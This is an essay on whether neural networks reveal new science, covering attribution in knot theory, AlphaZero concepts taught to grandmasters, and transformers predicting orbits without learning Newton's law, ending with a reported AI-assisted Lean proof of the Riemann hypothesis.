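Here r is the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its tightest point. The theorem allows a bigger gap when r is small, which is rare even for knots of large volume. The attribution scores contained a hint of this too, since the injectivity radius was among the next most important invariants after the first three. But the team could not have learned from the network's accuracy that the first conjecture was false, because they had measured that accuracy on typical knots.

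*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a critical review, gives the network little credit. It points out that the machine learning established only that three geometric invariants largely predict the signature. People chose the dozen or so candidates, built the dataset, plotted the slope, and stated and proved the theorem. Google DeepMind (2021) is more generous, saying that attribution guided the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby to the natural slope.

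Both descriptions are fair. Cutting a list from twelve to three is a modest step, but topologists had studied these invariants for a long time without taking it. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), the theorem surprised some of them because the geometric and algebraic quantities it relates seem very different. The shortlist also doesn't depend on one network or attribution method. *KAN* (2024) describes a different kind of network, whose diagram shows which inputs matter without a separate attribution method. Given 17 invariants, this network also relied mostly on the real part of μ, and slightly on its imaginary part and on λ.

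Gradients can be misleading, as the tests of saliency maps showed. In this project, a misleading score would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time, but it couldn't have produced a false theorem, because the proof doesn't rely on the network.

Davies and colleagues' second success concerned a 40-year-old conjecture about rearrangements of a list. For certain pairs of rearrangements, mathematicians can calculate a polynomial and draw a diagram of arrows linking all the rearrangements in between. According to the conjecture, the diagram determines the polynomial even without labels on the arrows. A network learned to predict the polynomials reasonably well. Attribution then showed that arrows of one type appeared unusually often in the parts of the diagram that mattered most to its predictions, although the network's inputs did not include the arrows' types.

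This led the mathematicians to a way to split each diagram in two, and they proved that the polynomial follows from the two parts. Their method uses the labels, so it doesn't settle the conjecture. Proving the stronger claim that any split of this kind works would settle it. The team checked that claim on about three million diagrams but still presented it as a conjecture. That was the right choice, since their first claim about knots had also held on large datasets before it turned out to be false.

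### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lack.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that satisfied

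v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Among the directions that qualified, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave only a few parts of the network involved. They called each such direction a concept. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers some plans because they contain more of something, such as active pieces, and that v measures it. For other concepts the inequality runs the other way, because the plan avoids something.

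The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it, meaning that it chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently express them better than human games did.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the four grandmasters who then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

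| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and their numbers don't support a stronger claim. The average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is much less certain than they suggest. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of scores that fits their counts of better, unchanged and worse results.

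It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, it learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. The players may have learned the concepts, or only that the answers to these puzzles tend to be strange. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves, but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

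In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained how the pawn had become a target. This player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

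The grandmaster could explain the move, but nobody has stated the concept. Schut and colleagues say it involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, a description that could fit much good chess. They admit that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. The knot theorists ended with a formula that any mathematician can apply to a new knot, while the grandmasters gained, at best, a better feel for certain positions.

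The players did not grasp some ideas even in that form. One concept in the preprint involves gaining space while a pawn down. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position with this concept before any teaching, then missed its move in another afterwards. In other cases, the players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton

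In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very well without knowing why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Newton's law of gravitation applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law or only Kepler's ellipses.

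Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were close to perfect by the usual standard for predictive models, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a hundred steps.

To find out what the network had learned, they tested how it generalises from a few examples. A physicist who thinks in Newton's terms describes a planet by its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities involved, and expects planets in similar states to behave alike. The test had four steps:

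1. Make 100 small datasets, each of which labels 100 points on various orbits with a number calculated from the state by a simple formula.
2. Retrain a copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Record what each copy predicts for new orbits.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states receive similar predictions, and compare the results with those of a model that is given the state directly.

The network did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

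In a second, more direct test, the researchers retrained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force on planets in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples produced five formulas, none of which was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. With a simple model that received the true states, symbolic regression found the correct law all five times, so the task was possible.

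The experiment shows that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law or any other single law that the search could find. It doesn't show that the network contains these five formulas, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, that formula will change with the sample.

Vafa and colleagues tried to make the problem easier by simulating only pairs of bodies with similar masses and by showing the network part of each test orbit during retraining. The resulting formula was still wrong. They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models at the time. Each model received the true force at 10 of 450 points on an orbit and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. All three models are also now well behind the best.

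An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without learning much about what it predicts. Researchers trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers retrained one network to reconstruct the board, it put some pieces in the wrong place, but the incorrect board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had tracked only as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move, because its training didn't require more.

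### What the orbit test can show

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the test can only check for a theory someone has already named. A network that fails the test for Newton's mechanics might be using scattered rules of thumb, or a good theory that nobody thought to test for.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed but blame the way Vafa's team set it up. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned the order of the bins and represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud. Without a reliable measure of distance, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

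They made three changes. They gave the network actual coordinates in place of bins. They added noise to the training data, so that small errors would not build up as the network continued an orbit. Finally, they limited how far back it could look. The last change matters because of how Newton's mechanics works. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

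Two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the acceleration from the gravitational force. When the network was given a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With a short history, it had little curve to continue, and Liu and colleagues found representations of Newton's forces inside it.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the first study that transformers can't learn physics. It also reinforces the point that accurate predictions don't show what a model has learned, since a model can predict an orbit using either ellipses or forces. But Liu and colleagues tested a simpler problem, in which one planet orbits a sun whose mass never changes. They also shortened the network's memory because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the recent past. Someone studying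 an unknown system would have to guess which restriction to impose. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data with a different kind of network, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

The knot theorists learned something new because they could test their idea without the network. After writing down a claim about slope and signature, they could look for counterexamples and then prove a version that holds without exception.

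The orbit researchers also had an independent check, a law that physicists have known for more than 300 years. They used it to detect that the network's forces were wrong. Researchers looking for an unknown law would have no such check, so they would have to test any ideas they got from the network on the domain itself, as Boge and Mosig recommend and the knot theorists did.

In the chess study, AlphaZero was the source of both the lessons and the answers used to score the grandmasters. The scores therefore measure how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, not whether they played better chess. AlphaZero is so strong that agreeing with it more often probably does mean playing better, but it can make mistakes, and a move that suits a program with enormous powers of calculation may be a poor choice for a person who has to find the moves that follow. It would be fairly easy to check for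 improvement independently, either by having a different chess program judge the grandmasters' moves or by having them play games from these positions before and after the lessons and comparing the results.

People may know that a proof is correct without understanding why. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026). Claude's account in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to release it. According to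 Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself. One team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, as Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, but someone still has to translate it into mathematics that people can read. Mathematicians want that translation because they value proofs partly for the concepts that show why a statement is true. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory of that kind and how much is a very long application of known techniques.
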